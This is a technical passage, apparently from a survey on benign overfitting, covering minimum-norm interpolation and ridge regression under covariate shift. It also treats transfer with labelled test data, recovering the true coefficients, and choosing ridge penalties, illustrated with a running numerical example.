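The covariance of real test inputs rarely has the same eigenvectors as the training covariance. Tang and colleagues drop the assumption that the eigenvectors match and allow any test covariance, including one that correlates strong directions with weak ones. The mean of the test inputs may also change, because Σ_test is the average of xxᵀ, and shifting mean-zero inputs by a fixed vector m only adds mmᵀ to it.

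The training inputs must still have a few strong directions and many weak ones, but their coordinates no longer have to be independent. Tang and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian inputs and the same condition on the Gram matrix of the weak directions that Tsigler and Bartlett use.

### Three matrices

Take the eigenvectors of the training covariance as axes. Let Σ_S and Σ_W be the training covariances of the strong and the weak coordinates, both diagonal, and let Γ_S and Γ_W be the corresponding blocks of Σ_test, which can be any covariance matrices. Tang and colleagues define

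T = Σ_S^(−1/2) Γ_S Σ_S^(−1/2), U = Σ_W Γ_W, V = Σ_W².

T is the test covariance of the strong coordinates after rescaling each to training variance 1. U is the test variance in the weak directions, weighted by the training variance in those directions. V is the value of U when the test and training covariances are equal.

The variance bound extends the one that Mallinar and colleagues proved for shared eigenvectors. If tᵢ now stands for the test variance along the i-th training eigenvector, their sums of tᵢ/vᵢ over the strong directions and of tᵢvᵢ over the weak ones are tr(T) and tr(U), where tr is the trace. Since R_k equals c²/tr(V), the bound becomes, up to constants:

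variance: σ² [ (k/n) · tr(T)/k + (n/R_k) · tr(U)/tr(V) ].

For lost signal the bound is

bias: B · [ ‖T‖ + (n/r_k) · ‖Γ_W‖/‖Σ_W‖ ],

where B is the bound of Tsigler and Bartlett without a shift and ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, that is the largest variance along any single direction. Each term of the old bound thus picks up a factor for the shift, and without a shift the old bound comes back. As before, an explicit penalty λ only turns c into λ + c.

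The two bounds depend on the shift in different ways. Fitted noise points in random directions, so the error it adds depends on an average, given by the trace. The lost signal is a particular vector that could lie in the direction where the test variance grew most, so its bound uses the largest eigenvalue.

Little changes when the test and training covariances do not share eigenvectors. Both traces depend only on the test variances along the training eigenvectors, so correlations among weak directions do not affect the noise bound. Correlations between the strong and weak parts of an input can at most double the error, because (a + b)² never exceeds 2a² + 2b².

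### Overall size and concentration

A benign training distribution needs a high effective rank in its weak directions. According to Tang and colleagues, the test distribution doesn't, because only the overall magnitude of its weak variances matters, not how evenly they are distributed. The shared example supports this for fitted noise, with some qualifications.

The overall size of the test variances matters. Raising every weak test variance a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, increases the weak noise term from 0.01 to about 1. The weak coefficients, whose squared length is 9.6, then contribute 0.96 to the excess risk. The total excess risk is about 1.0, no better than always predicting zero.

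If the total weak variance stays at 10 but all of it is in one of the 10,000 weak directions, the trace of U is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. This equals the trace of V, so the noise term does not change. The bias bound, which limits the lost signal, rises from 0.01 to about 1, because the largest weak variance is 10,000 times what it was and multiplying by n/r_k = 0.01 leaves a factor of about 100.

Most of that jump in the bound comes from allowing for the worst test direction. The interpolant misses about an eleventh of the signal in the strong directions and compensates on the training samples with coefficients of squared length about 0.08 in the weak directions. A test direction aligned with those coefficients would add 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 to the test error, so the bound is about right for the worst direction. But a direction fixed before the training set is drawn captures, on average, only one ten-thousandth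 of that squared length, so it adds an expected 0.00008, the same as without the shift.

Concentration makes the outcome less predictable because the noise contribution now depends on a single fitted coefficient. The contribution still averages about 0.01, but with Gaussian noise about one training set in twenty gives nearly four times as much. All of this assumes that the test distribution does not depend on the fitted coefficients. If the variance of 10 were placed along the fitted noise, the contribution would be 9.6 × 10 = 96.

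"Overall magnitude" is also imprecise when the training variances of the weak directions differ. Suppose half of the weak directions have training variance 0.0015 and half have 0.0005, which keeps the total at 10. A total test variance of 10 gives a noise factor of 1.2 if it is all in the first half, which absorbed more of the noise, and 0.4 if it is all in the second.

The effect of extra test variance also depends on whether the training inputs already had it. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) studies changes to a covariance common to training and test inputs. Adding m directions of any size to that covariance changes the noise term by at most 3m/n in units of σ², so one new direction of variance a million changes it by at most 0.03 with 100 samples. If the same variance appears only at test, in a direction that was weak in training, the expected added error in the shared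 example is about 960.

### Sample sizes and the 1/n rate

Tang and colleagues list conditions under which the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/n:

- The number of strong directions stays bounded, and R_k grows at least like n².
- ‖T‖, tr(U)/tr(V) and (n/r_k) · ‖Γ_W‖/‖Σ_W‖ all stay bounded.
- The true coefficients in the strong directions stay bounded (after division by the training standard deviations), and the signal in the weak directions contributes at most order 1/n to the variance of the labels.
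- The total penalty λ + c grows no faster than √n.

The shared example sits right on two of these limits, with R_k = 10,000 = n² and c = 10 = √n.

The theorem also requires a minimum number of samples, which grows like k if the strong directions keep roughly their training covariance, and like k³ in the worst case, for instance when the test inputs lie mostly along one strong direction. For k = 5, these rates give 5 and 125 before any constants, so 100 samples might not be enough for a severe shift. The minimum is also higher if the strong variances are very unequal or the total penalty is large. As before, n must stay below r_k.

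In their simulations, Tang and colleagues fitted minimum-norm interpolants to Gaussian data with 10 strong directions of variance 1 and n² weak directions of variance n^(−1.5). At n = 100 the weak directions are those of the shared example. The noise variance was 0.1, and the true coefficients, of squared length 1, were equal across the strong directions. For each n they generated a random test covariance and scaled it so that either ‖T‖ or tr(U)/tr(V) was 5, 25 or 100 while the other stayed at 1. They averaged results over 10 runs, each with 1,000 test samples.

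The excess risk fell with a fitted slope near −1 on logarithmic axes in every case, which is the 1/n rate. Larger shifts raised the curves without changing their slope much. This matches the formula, in which a ratio tr(U)/tr(V) of 100 should raise the weak noise term from 0.1/n to 10/n.

The design is favourable in that it holds the ratio of test to training variance fixed while the weak training variances shrink with n, so the test variances shrink too. At a ratio of 100, the average test variance in a weak direction is 0.1 for n = 100 but about 0.003 for n = 1,000. If it had stayed at 0.1, the weak noise term would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.3. The test covariances also had no correlation between strong and weak directions, and their random weak blocks did not concentrate the variance in one direction. The simulations therefore do not test the more doubtful part of the bias bound.

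Tang and colleagues call their bound sharp because it reproduces known results in two special cases, no shift and no weak directions. They have no general lower bound to match it, but they prove that ridge regression can do much worse than the 1/n rate when the test variance in the weak directions is large, in a case where principal component regression still reaches that rate.

### Adding labelled test examples

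The simplest way to use labelled examples from the test distribution is to pool them with the training data and find the shortest coefficient vector that fits every example. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024) work out the excess risk of this vector in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*. Giving the test examples more weight would not change this vector, because a vector that fits every example exactly does so under any positive weights. The method needs only the matrix XᵀX and the vector Xᵀy from each source, not the individual records, so it could suit hospitals that cannot share patient data.

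Song and colleagues first keep the inputs the same and let the true coefficients differ by a vector δ between the two sources. Suppose there are n₁ examples from the training distribution and n₂ from the test distribution, n in total, and all p features are independent with variance 1. For large samples the excess risk of the pooled interpolant is

σ² n/(p − n) + ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p) + ‖δ‖² n₁(p − n₁)/(p(p − n)),

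where θ* holds the true coefficients of the test distribution. More data recover more signal, which shrinks the middle term. They also bring n closer to p, which inflates the other two. Pooling therefore hurts whenever ‖θ*‖²/σ² is below p²/((p − n)(p − n₂)), even if both sources are identical. With 600 features, 100 test examples and 300 others, that threshold is 3.6.

The transfer method of Kim and colleagues, which starts from the old interpolant and moves it the shortest distance that fits the test examples, avoids much of this inflation. With the same noise variance in both sources, its expected excess risk is

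σ² n₂/(p − n₂ − 1) + (1 − n₂/p) [ ‖θ*‖²(1 − n₁/p) + ‖δ‖² n₁/p + σ² n₁/(p − n₁ − 1) ].

No denominator contains p − n, so the combined sample size n can approach p without causing divergence. Transfer outperforms using the test examples alone exactly when (‖θ*‖² − ‖δ‖²)/σ² exceeds p/(p − n₁ − 1). This condition does not depend on the number of test examples.

The table evaluates both formulas for 600 features, 100 test examples, σ² = 1 and ‖θ*‖² = 5. Always predicting zero would cost 5.

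| Training-distribution examples added | Pooled, δ = 0 | Pooled, ‖δ‖² = 1 | Transfer, δ = 0 | Transfer, ‖δ‖² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| 300 | 3.67 | 4.42 | 3.12 | 3.54 |
| 450 | 11.42 | 13.67 | 3.76 | 4.38 |

When the coefficients differ, pooling stops helping at about 295 added examples. Sur (2025) plots this case in *Data Integration* and also finds that, with a strong enough signal, pooling helps only up to a certain number of added examples. For transfer, Kim and colleagues give the best number explicitly, and here it is 299. Song and colleagues show how to estimate the signal and the shift from the data, so a user can decide whether to pool.

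For covariate shift, Song and colleagues keep the coefficients fixed and assume shared eigenvectors, though Sur reports that newer work can relax this assumption. They also keep all variances within fixed bounds, which excludes benign overfitting. In their main example, the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction, while the training inputs have variance κ in half the directions and 1/κ in the other half. Increasing κ makes the shift larger, which lowers the pooled interpolant's error if n₁ is below p/2 and raises it if above.

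The cost of fitting noise explains the reversal. With fewer than p/2 training examples, the interpolant can fit their noise in the high-variance half, where small coefficients suffice. With more, it has to use the low-variance half as well. That takes large coefficients, and the test inputs have more variance there than the training inputs did. (This compares pooling with and without a shift. Whether pooling beats the test examples alone has no simple formula, but in the numerical examples it does when n₁ is small.)

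Kim and colleagues' bounds allow both kinds of shift at once and do not require shared eigenvectors. However, their bound on the noise that the old data add is loose because it divides by the smallest training variance. For the shared example with another 100 examples from the same distribution, this bound is more than 30 before constants, while a direct estimate is about 0.01.

Kim and colleagues ran experiments with 25 test examples, three other sources of 75 examples each, and between 300 and 1,000 features. Pooling did very badly under every shift they tried. Transfer from a single source beat using the test examples alone, even when ‖δ‖² was 60% of ‖θ*‖². Once they also rotated the eigenvectors arbitrarily, transfer from one of the three sources did harm. They used cross-validation on the test examples to detect and exclude that source, and a weighted average of the other two did better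 than any competitor. They have not proved that this step always finds the right sources.

Pooling can still be the better choice when nothing shifts. In the shared example, fitting 100 examples gives an excess risk of 0.059. Pooling them with 100 more from the same distribution lowers it to about 0.044, while transfer gives about 0.061. Pooling averages the noise over all 200 examples. Transfer keeps all the noise from the test examples and can only recover lost signal, and hardly any signal was lost here.

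Neither pooling nor transfer offsets the harm from a hundredfold increase in the weak test variances. With 100 labelled test examples, the total weak variance is 1,000, so an interpolant fitted to them alone shrinks the signal to about 9% and has an excess risk of roughly 0.85. Adding the 100 original training examples by either method raises the excess risk to about 1.0, because the noise from those examples is spread over 10,000 weak directions and the test examples can correct it along only 100 of them.

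### Using the test covariance without labels

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, need no test labels at all. Their method uses labelled training data and both covariance matrices, which unlabelled inputs can supply. If the true coefficients have length at most 1, their estimator is

θ̂_A = A Σ⁻¹ · (1/n) Xᵀy.

With A equal to the identity, this estimates θ* without bias but with a lot of noise. The matrix A, called a preconditioner, shrinks the directions in which that noise would cost too much at test. Liu and colleagues choose A to minimise

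‖(I − A)ᵀ Σ_test (I − A)‖ + (C/n) · tr(Σ_test A Σ⁻¹ Aᵀ),

where C depends on the noise variance and the training distribution. The first term is the most signal that the shrinkage could lose on test inputs, and the second bounds the noise. Standard convex optimisation finds the minimum.

They also prove that no method can beat this one by more than a constant factor in the worst case over true coefficients of length at most 1. The result holds for every pair of covariances, whether or not they share eigenvectors. More training data can only lower the guaranteed error, because n appears only in the noise term.

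In the shared example, one simple choice of A keeps the strong directions and sets every weak coefficient to zero. Its excess risk is about 0.11 regardless of the weak test variances. This is far lower than the interpolant's 1.0 after the hundredfold increase, but higher than the interpolant's 0.059 without a shift. The estimator uses the true covariance where least squares would use the sample covariance, so random variation in the inputs adds to its error.

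The formal optimum would also shrink the strong coefficients, because it guards against true coefficients in the weak directions as well. The covariances may be hard to obtain, since estimating an inverse covariance in 10,005 dimensions takes a great many unlabelled inputs unless A discards most of the directions.

Liu and colleagues therefore ask how well stochastic gradient descent does without this knowledge. It updates the coefficients after each training example, and their version passes through the data once, with step sizes that shrink in stages. Gradient descent started from zero would eventually converge to the minimum-norm interpolant, but a single pass stops well before that. It fits the coefficients along directions of large training variance and leaves the others near zero, much like a preconditioner with ones for the high-variance directions and zeros for the rest.

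They prove that this is nearly optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when the training variances fall like i^(−a) with a above 1 and the shift follows a similar power law. The true coefficients must also be concentrated enough in the high-variance directions, as measured by an exponent s. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs s to be at least 1 − 1/a. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, lowers this requirement. For a = 2, it falls from 1/2 to just above 1/6. These results assume step sizes and momentum chosen to suit the problem.

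More training data can also bring no improvement until the sample is large. In one of their examples, the test inputs vary equally in the first d₀ training directions, so good predictions require accurate coefficients in all of them. The bound on the test error stays flat until n reaches about d₀^(a+1) and then falls quickly, while the error on the training distribution declines steadily throughout. With a = 2, the bound starts to fall at about 1,000 samples for d₀ = 10 and about 8,000 for d₀ = 20.

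## Recovering the true coefficients

Sometimes the goal is to estimate the coefficients themselves, as when a medical researcher wants to know how much a treatment changes an outcome, or a physicist wants to reconstruct a field from indirect measurements. Accuracy is then usually measured by the parameter error, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², which is the formula (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ_test(θ̂ − θ*) with Σ_test set to the identity. Recovering the coefficients is therefore the same problem as predicting on test inputs that have variance 1 in every direction, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* treats it as a case of covariate shift.

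The severity of the shift depends on the training inputs. If they already have variance 1 in every direction, there is no shift, and the excess risk formulas of Hastie and colleagues also give the parameter error. In the shared example, the variance stays at 1 in the strong directions but rises from 0.001 to 1 in each of the 10,000 weak ones. The variance formula of Mallinar and colleagues then gives a noise term of 10 instead of 0.01 for the weak directions, while the term for the strong directions stays at 0.05.

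The parameter error also depends on the units of the features, because it weights errors in all coefficients equally. Rewriting a fitted model with a feature in grams instead of kilograms divides that feature's coefficient by 1,000 and its contribution to the parameter error by a million, although every prediction stays the same.

### Lost signal and stored noise

The two parts of the interpolant's error, the lost signal −Πθ* and the fitted noise Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, are perpendicular, so their squared lengths simply add. Averaged over the noise,

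parameter error = ‖Πθ*‖² + σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹).

No ridge penalty can bring the squared coefficient error below ‖Πθ*‖². Like the interpolant, every ridge solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it has no component outside their span. In the shared example this lower bound is about 10/110, or 0.09, which is low only because the signal lies in the strong directions. If the signal lay in a single weak direction, about 99% of its squared length would fall outside the span.

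A method can get below the floor only if it uses additional information. For example, if the five strong directions are known, running ordinary least squares on those alone gives a parameter error of about 0.05.

The noise term is much larger. The matrix XXᵀ has five eigenvalues near 110 and 95 near 10, so the trace of its inverse is about 5/110 + 95/10 = 9.55. Nearly all of this comes from the 10,000 weak coefficients, each only about 0.03 in size.

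*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) separates the information a model retains about its training labels (storage) from the information about the training sample that reaches its predictions on new inputs (expression). For classification, Nikolaou proves that every interpolating method stores exactly the same amount of label noise. Storage therefore cannot distinguish benign from harmful overfitting, but expression can. For minimum-norm least squares, expression matches the variance term of Bartlett and colleagues.

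The parameter error fits neither definition exactly. It counts noise that never reaches a prediction, but it measures squared length instead of bits, and the squared length of the fitted residual is about 95/c, where c is the total weak variance. If c were 100 instead of 10, the interpolant would fit the same noisy labels with about a tenth of the squared length in its weak coefficients. (It would also lose half of the signal.)

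### Tuning the penalty for recovery

An explicit penalty λ brings the total penalty in the shared example to τ = 10 + λ. As with prediction, the strong coefficients contribute τ²/(100 + τ)² from lost signal and 500/(100 + τ)² from noise. Only the weak coefficients' contribution changes, because it is no longer multiplied by 0.001.

Their squared length is about 10 · ‖(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y‖². The strong directions account for five dimensions of the label vector. In those five, the labels have a squared length of about 100 from the signal and 5 from the noise, and the inverse divides them by 100 + τ. The other 95 dimensions contain only noise, which the inverse divides by τ. The weak coefficients therefore contribute 1,050/(100 + τ)² + 950/τ², and the total is

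parameter error ≈ (τ² + 1,550)/(100 + τ)² + 950/τ².

| Estimate | Excess risk on the training distribution | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients zero | 1 | 1 |
| Interpolant, λ = 0 | 0.059 | 9.6 |
| Ridge, λ = 2.3 (best for prediction) | 0.058 | 6.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 87 (best for recovery) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Least squares on the five strong directions | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tuning the penalty hardly matters for prediction, but the best penalty cuts the error in estimating θ* by a factor of 25. The interpolant is a far worse estimate of θ* than a vector of zeros, and ridge regression beats the zero vector only when λ exceeds about 23.

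Cross-validation on the training data, the usual way of choosing λ, would select a value near 2.3 because it predicts best, leaving a parameter error of 6.4. Raising λ to 87 reduces the error to 0.38 but still does not recover the coefficients well. The fitted strong coefficients are only about half their true size, because a penalty large enough to suppress the weak coefficients also shrinks the strong ones. This shrinkage also more than quadruples the excess risk on the training distribution.

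### A negative penalty never helps

*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves that the ridge penalty that minimizes parameter error is never negative when n and p grow in proportion, with p larger than n. This holds for any fixed signal and any noise level. The best penalty for prediction can be negative, as discussed in a later section.

When the noise is independent of the inputs, a short calculation shows why, and it holds for every fixed X. Let sᵢ be the singular values of X and wᵢ the component of θ* along the i-th right singular vector. The expected parameter error at penalty λ is

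‖Πθ*‖² + Σᵢ (λ²wᵢ² + σ²sᵢ²)/(sᵢ² + λ)².

The wᵢ term is zero at λ = 0 and can only grow as λ moves away from zero, while the σ² term shrinks as λ rises. A negative penalty therefore makes both terms worse than at λ = 0, as long as XXᵀ + λI stays positive definite. A small positive penalty reduces the σ² term in proportion to λ but increases the wᵢ term only in proportion to λ², so the best penalty is strictly positive whenever σ² > 0.

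This argument requires the test covariance to be the identity. The penalty changes only the part of the error inside the span of the training inputs, and the lost signal Πθ* is perpendicular to that part. Under another test covariance, the two can interact in predictions, so overshooting inside the span can partly make up for the signal lost outside it.

Unlike this calculation, the theorem also covers labels that do not follow a linear model, in which case θ* is the best linear approximation. The same paper gives a limiting formula for the risk that does not treat the weak Gram matrix as an exact multiple of the identity. For the shared example, it gives a parameter error of about 9.7 for the interpolant and about 0.39 for the best ridge estimator, close to the rougher estimates above.

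Prediction and recovery need very different penalties here because the signal is larger in the strong directions. The paper shows that if θ* is random with no preferred direction, λ = pσ²/‖θ*‖² is best for every test covariance, where ‖θ*‖² is the average squared length. Tuning λ for prediction would then also tune it for recovery, though very little of θ* could be recovered from 100 samples in 10,005 dimensions.

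### When no ridge penalty is good enough

In the shared example, a single λ has to shrink the weak coefficients without shrinking the strong ones. Tang and colleagues prove that this conflict can limit how fast the error falls with more data. Their training inputs have k strong directions of variance 1, roughly √n weak directions with variances of order 1/√n, and zero variance in all other directions. The signal lies entirely in the strong directions, and the test covariance is the identity. For every positive λ, the error is then at least of order min(‖θ*‖², σ²)/√n.

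The rate comes from balancing noise in the weak directions against shrinkage in the strong ones. Each weak direction has a weight of n · 1/√n = √n (the number of samples times its variance), so ridge regression leaves noise of about σ²√n/(√n + λ)² in its coefficient. Over √n such directions, the noise adds up to about σ²n/(√n + λ)², which vanishes only if λ is much larger than √n. But λ also shrinks the coefficients in the strong directions, which have weight n, and this adds a squared error of about (λ/n)²‖θ*‖². The two terms balance when λ is of order n^(3/4), and both are then of order 1/√n.

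Setting λ = √n, which gives a 1/n rate when the test inputs have no weak part, leaves an error that does not shrink as n grows.

This result is limited as evidence about interpolation. The inputs vary in only about k + √n directions, fewer than n, so at λ = 0 the fit is ordinary least squares and does not reproduce the training noise. The theorem concerns ridge regression under a severe shift, whether or not the model could interpolate.

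Principal component regression avoids the conflict. It estimates the k directions of largest training variance, regresses the labels on those directions alone and sets every other coefficient to zero. In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, half of the data serve to find the directions and the other half to fit the coefficients. If the true signal lies wholly in the strong directions, they bound the excess risk, up to constants, by

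σ² tr(T)/n + ‖θ*‖² (v₁/v_k)² ‖Σ_test‖ Δ².

The term with tr(T) is the usual error from fitting k coefficients, where tr(T) is the previous section's shift measure for the strong directions. Δ measures how far the estimated directions tilt from the true ones. When a clear gap separates the strong variances from the weak ones, Δ is at most of order √(r/n), where r is the sum of all variances divided by the largest. In the example above, r stays bounded, so Δ² and the whole error are of order 1/n.

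Tang and colleagues also simulated this instance with 10 strong directions and noise variance 0.1, trying four ridge penalties. The best penalty was λ = n^(3/4), and its error fell with a slope of −0.48 on logarithmic axes. The slope for principal component regression was −0.99, and both slopes agree with the theory.

In the shared example, principal component regression on all 100 samples also does well. It keeps the five dimensions with eigenvalues near 110 and discards the other 95. This removes the term 950/τ² from the parameter error and leaves (100 + 1,550)/110², or about 0.14. Signal outside the span of the training inputs accounts for 0.09 of this, so the error is close to the minimum for any method that stays inside the span. The estimate's excess risk on the training distribution is about 0.05.

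However, the rate is slower than 1/n for inputs like these. Suppose the shared example has n² weak directions of variance n^(−1.5), as in the earlier simulations of Tang and colleagues, so that overfitting stays benign as n grows. The total weak variance is then √n, so r also grows. The same approximations give the following values.

| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolant, excess risk | 0.059 | 0.0007 |
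| Interpolant, parameter error | 9.6 | 100 |
| Best ridge penalty, parameter error | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Principal component regression, parameter error | 0.14 | 0.010 |

With more data, the interpolant predicts better but estimates θ* worse, with a parameter error that grows like √n. The error falls only like n^(−1/4) with the best penalty, and like 1/√n with principal component regression. The 1/n rate requires the total weak variance to stay bounded, which holds in Tang and colleagues' instance but not in their benign instance.

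These figures for principal component regression all assume that the signal lies in the strong directions. When it does not, the method incurs a loss that Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call "truncation bias" in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression*. If a fraction κ of the squared length of θ* lies in the retained directions, the method discards the remaining 1 − κ regardless of sample size.

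Their remedy splits the data in half. They compute a principal component fit on the first half, then a ridge fit on the second half that penalises the distance from the first fit instead of the distance from zero. They swap the halves, repeat both steps and average the two results. The split matters because a fit that already reproduces its own training labels would leave no residual to correct.

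For least squares, Wu and colleagues derive the exact limiting prediction risk on the training distribution. Calibrated principal component regression beats the plain version when a noticeable part of the signal lies in low-variance directions, and it beats ridge regression when most of the signal lies in the retained directions. They do not study parameter error directly.

The correction can work only if the data vary enough along the discarded directions to estimate their coefficients. In the shared example, a weak direction has a weight of 0.05 in a half-sample of 50, and the implicit penalty is 10. The ridge step would therefore recover about half a percent of any coefficient in a weak direction, while adding some noise to all 10,000.

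### What the interpolant estimates without bias

Statisticians often defend ordinary least squares with the Gauss–Markov theorem. By this theorem, when there are fewer coefficients (p) than samples (n), least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates that are linear in the labels. In *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) work out how much of this result still holds when p exceeds n.

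For fixed training inputs, averaging the interpolant over the noise gives θ* − Πθ*, the projection of θ* onto the span of those inputs. The interpolant is therefore an unbiased estimate of this projection but generally a biased estimate of θ*. Because the projection depends on the sampled inputs, two researchers with different samples from the same population would be estimating different vectors.

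Shen and colleagues compare all estimates Ly, for a fixed matrix L, whose predictions at the training inputs are correct on average. These estimates all have the same variance along any direction in the span of the training inputs. Only the interpolant has zero variance along every perpendicular direction. They also show that the classical conclusion holds only in part, because the interpolant does not have the smallest variance for every combination of the coefficients. With one sample, two features and X = [1, 0], the interpolant is (y, 0). The estimate (y, αy) has a larger variance in the second coefficient, but a smaller variance than the interpolant for some combinations of the two coefficients.

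This recommendation is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem only compares interpolants with each other. Being correct on average at the training inputs requires XL = I, so every estimate in the comparison satisfies XLy = y and fits the noisy labels exactly. Ridge and principal component regression are excluded because they are biased at the training inputs. In the shared example, the minimum-norm interpolant's variance of 9.55 is the smallest that any estimate in the comparison can have, but accepting some bias reduces the total error to 0.38 or 0.14.

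Recovering one coefficient can be much easier than recovering all of them. In a randomised experiment, a researcher can estimate the average effect of the treatment by fitting separate regressions to the treated and untreated groups and taking the difference between the two intercepts. Shen and colleagues simulated this with more covariates than samples. When the minimised norm included the intercept, the estimate had a large bias, especially if the covariates were independent with variance 1.

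The intercept shrinks here as the constant function did in the wave example of Muthukumar and colleagues. With p such covariates, its estimate is only about n/p of its true value.

Leaving the intercept out of the norm removed nearly all of the bias. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates also varied less than the plain difference between group averages, and the reduction in variability was largest when the covariates had a few strong directions. The pattern was the same in a simulated observational study, where the treatment's coefficient was also left out of the norm.

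Cross-validated ridge regression chose penalties at or near zero in all of these simulations, so it gave almost the same estimates as the interpolant. This does not contradict the shared example, because the quantity of interest here was a coefficient that neither method penalised, and the noise in the many other coefficients did not count.

Interpolation also rules out the usual way of measuring uncertainty, because the training residuals are all zero. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance from leave-one-out residuals, which are the errors on each sample when the model is fit without it. When p exceeds n, this estimate is too high on average, by an amount that depends on the signal and the inputs.

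They then built 90% confidence intervals for the mean label at a new input. With a few strong directions and Gaussian noise, the intervals contained the true value 89% to 91% of the time. With independent inputs of equal variance, coverage was only 64% at 25 samples and never more than 88%, and the intervals became uselessly wide as n approached p. The intervals account for noise but not for lost signal, which is large in the equal-variance case. Because these intervals are for a prediction, they do not show that reliable intervals are possible for all the individual coefficients.

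### Coefficients from yes-or-no labels

Recovery is even harder when the training labels give only the sign of the quantity of interest. In *Task Shift*, LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) fit the minimum-norm interpolant to ±1 labels, the signs of xᵀθ*, and ask how well it predicts xᵀθ* itself. The inputs are Gaussian and their distribution stays the same, so only the task changes. They measure excess risk on the training distribution, but they analyze each coefficient separately.

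Suppose that t of the true coefficients are non-zero, with t small compared with √n, and let S be the variance of xᵀθ*. In the limit, the fraction of a true coefficient that survives is

√(2/(πS)) · b/(1 + b), where b ≈ n vᵢ/c.

The factor b/(1 + b) is the shrinkage from the implicit penalty. The other factor comes from the signs, because the best linear prediction of the sign of a Gaussian variable with variance S is √(2/(πS)) times that variable. Every coefficient is therefore off by this factor even with unlimited data. The two tasks agree only if S is 2/π, about 0.64, and the implicit penalty is negligible in every direction that carries signal. No method could avoid this error for signals of all sizes, because doubling θ* leaves every sign unchanged.

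In the shared example with noise-free signs as labels, S is 1 and about 73% of each strong coefficient survives, compared with 91% before. The part of the signs that no linear function can fit has variance 1 − 2/π and acts like label noise. The excess risk is about 0.09, and the parameter error is about 3.6.

LaBonte and colleagues also consider dense random signals, assuming for simplicity that xᵀθ* has the same magnitude for every training input. In this setting, either the interpolant fitted to the real-valued labels does not predict well, or replacing those labels with their signs adds an error that does not vanish.

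LaBonte and colleagues prove that, despite the shrinkage, the t largest entries of the interpolant (in absolute value) identify the non-zero coefficients with high probability, under conditions on the variances. Least squares on a small set of m examples with real-valued labels can then estimate the sizes of these coefficients with an error of order tσ²/m. Without noise, t examples are enough to recover them exactly. If S is known, rescaling the t largest entries can replace the extra labels.

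The shared example shows how this can succeed even when the parameter error is large. With the original noisy labels and a signal spread equally over the five strong directions, the fitted strong coefficients are about 0.41, give or take 0.09. The stored noise is large in total, but it is spread so thinly that the largest of the 10,000 weak coefficients is typically about 0.12. Keeping the five largest entries would therefore usually select the right directions, and least squares on them would reduce the parameter error from 9.6 to about 0.05.

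In simulations with two non-zero coefficients, the two-step method worked even when the implicit penalty was too large for the interpolant fitted to real-valued labels to predict well. The method depends on a sparse signal and uncorrelated features. If the few important directions are unknown combinations of the measured features, the largest entries no longer identify them.

### Measurements that magnify fine detail

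In the shared example, recovery gives the weak directions far more weight than prediction does. Some problems in physics reverse this. *Benign overfitting in Fixed Dimension via Physics-Informed Learning with Smooth Inductive Bias* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover an unknown function f from noisy values of a differential operator applied to f. One example is the Poisson equation u = Δf, where Δ, the Laplacian, adds up the second derivatives of f. The data are noisy values of u at n random points, and the goal is to recover f.

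If f is a sum of waves, the Laplacian multiplies each wave by its squared frequency, up to sign. The interpolant fits the noisy values of u exactly, and it fits most of the noise with high-frequency waves, which are the weak directions here. Recovering f from u divides each wave by its squared frequency, which removes nearly all of this noise. Measuring the error in f instead of u therefore works like a shift that shrinks the test variance of the weak directions.

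Wong and colleagues bound the mean squared error that fitted noise adds to f when the operator multiplies the i-th wave by about i^q. Apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the features, the bound is of order n^(−2q) or 1/n, whichever is larger. For ordinary regression q is zero, so the bound does not shrink with n, which matches the tempered overfitting that researchers expect when the number of input variables is fixed. For any positive q, the added error vanishes as n grows. In two dimensions the Laplacian has q = 1, which gives the 1/n rate.

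The lost signal also vanishes, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of f and the norm the interpolant minimises. The rate is slower if the norm does not favour low frequencies strongly enough, but beyond a certain smoothness the choice of norm no longer affects it.

They tested the idea with neural networks on a two-dimensional Poisson equation whose solution f is a product of two sine waves. The network that interpolated noisy values of Δf recovered f with little harm from the noise, while a network that interpolated noisy values of f directly did not overfit benignly.

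The theorem requires the operator and the norm to share the same waves as eigenfunctions, although some of the experiments went beyond this. Its feature-dependent factor is constant for well-behaved sub-Gaussian features but can grow with n in the worst case, which could cancel the benefit.

The result also applies only to measurements that magnify fine detail. This excludes a scanner that records a blurred image. Blurring weakens fine detail, so undoing the blur magnifies any noise the interpolant has fitted at high frequencies.

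## The best ridge penalty under a known shift

In the shared example, the best ridge penalty is near 2 for prediction on the training distribution but about 87 for recovering the coefficients, because the two goals weight the errors differently. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* gives an exact large-sample formula for the risk, which someone who knows the test covariance can use to choose the penalty. Depending on the shift, the best penalty can be large, zero or negative.

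### An exact formula for the risk

The formula holds in the limit where n and p grow in proportion and the training variances stay within fixed bounds. It replaces the approximate total penalty c + λ with an exact one, τ, which solves

τ = λ + Σᵢ vᵢ · τ/(τ + n vᵢ).

A weak direction adds almost its whole variance to the total penalty, because n vᵢ is small compared with τ. A strong direction adds only about τ/n. In the shared example τ is 10.4 at λ = 0, slightly above the earlier estimate of 10. (The paper divides everything by n and writes μ for τ/n, which it describes as regularisation "self-induced" by the data.)

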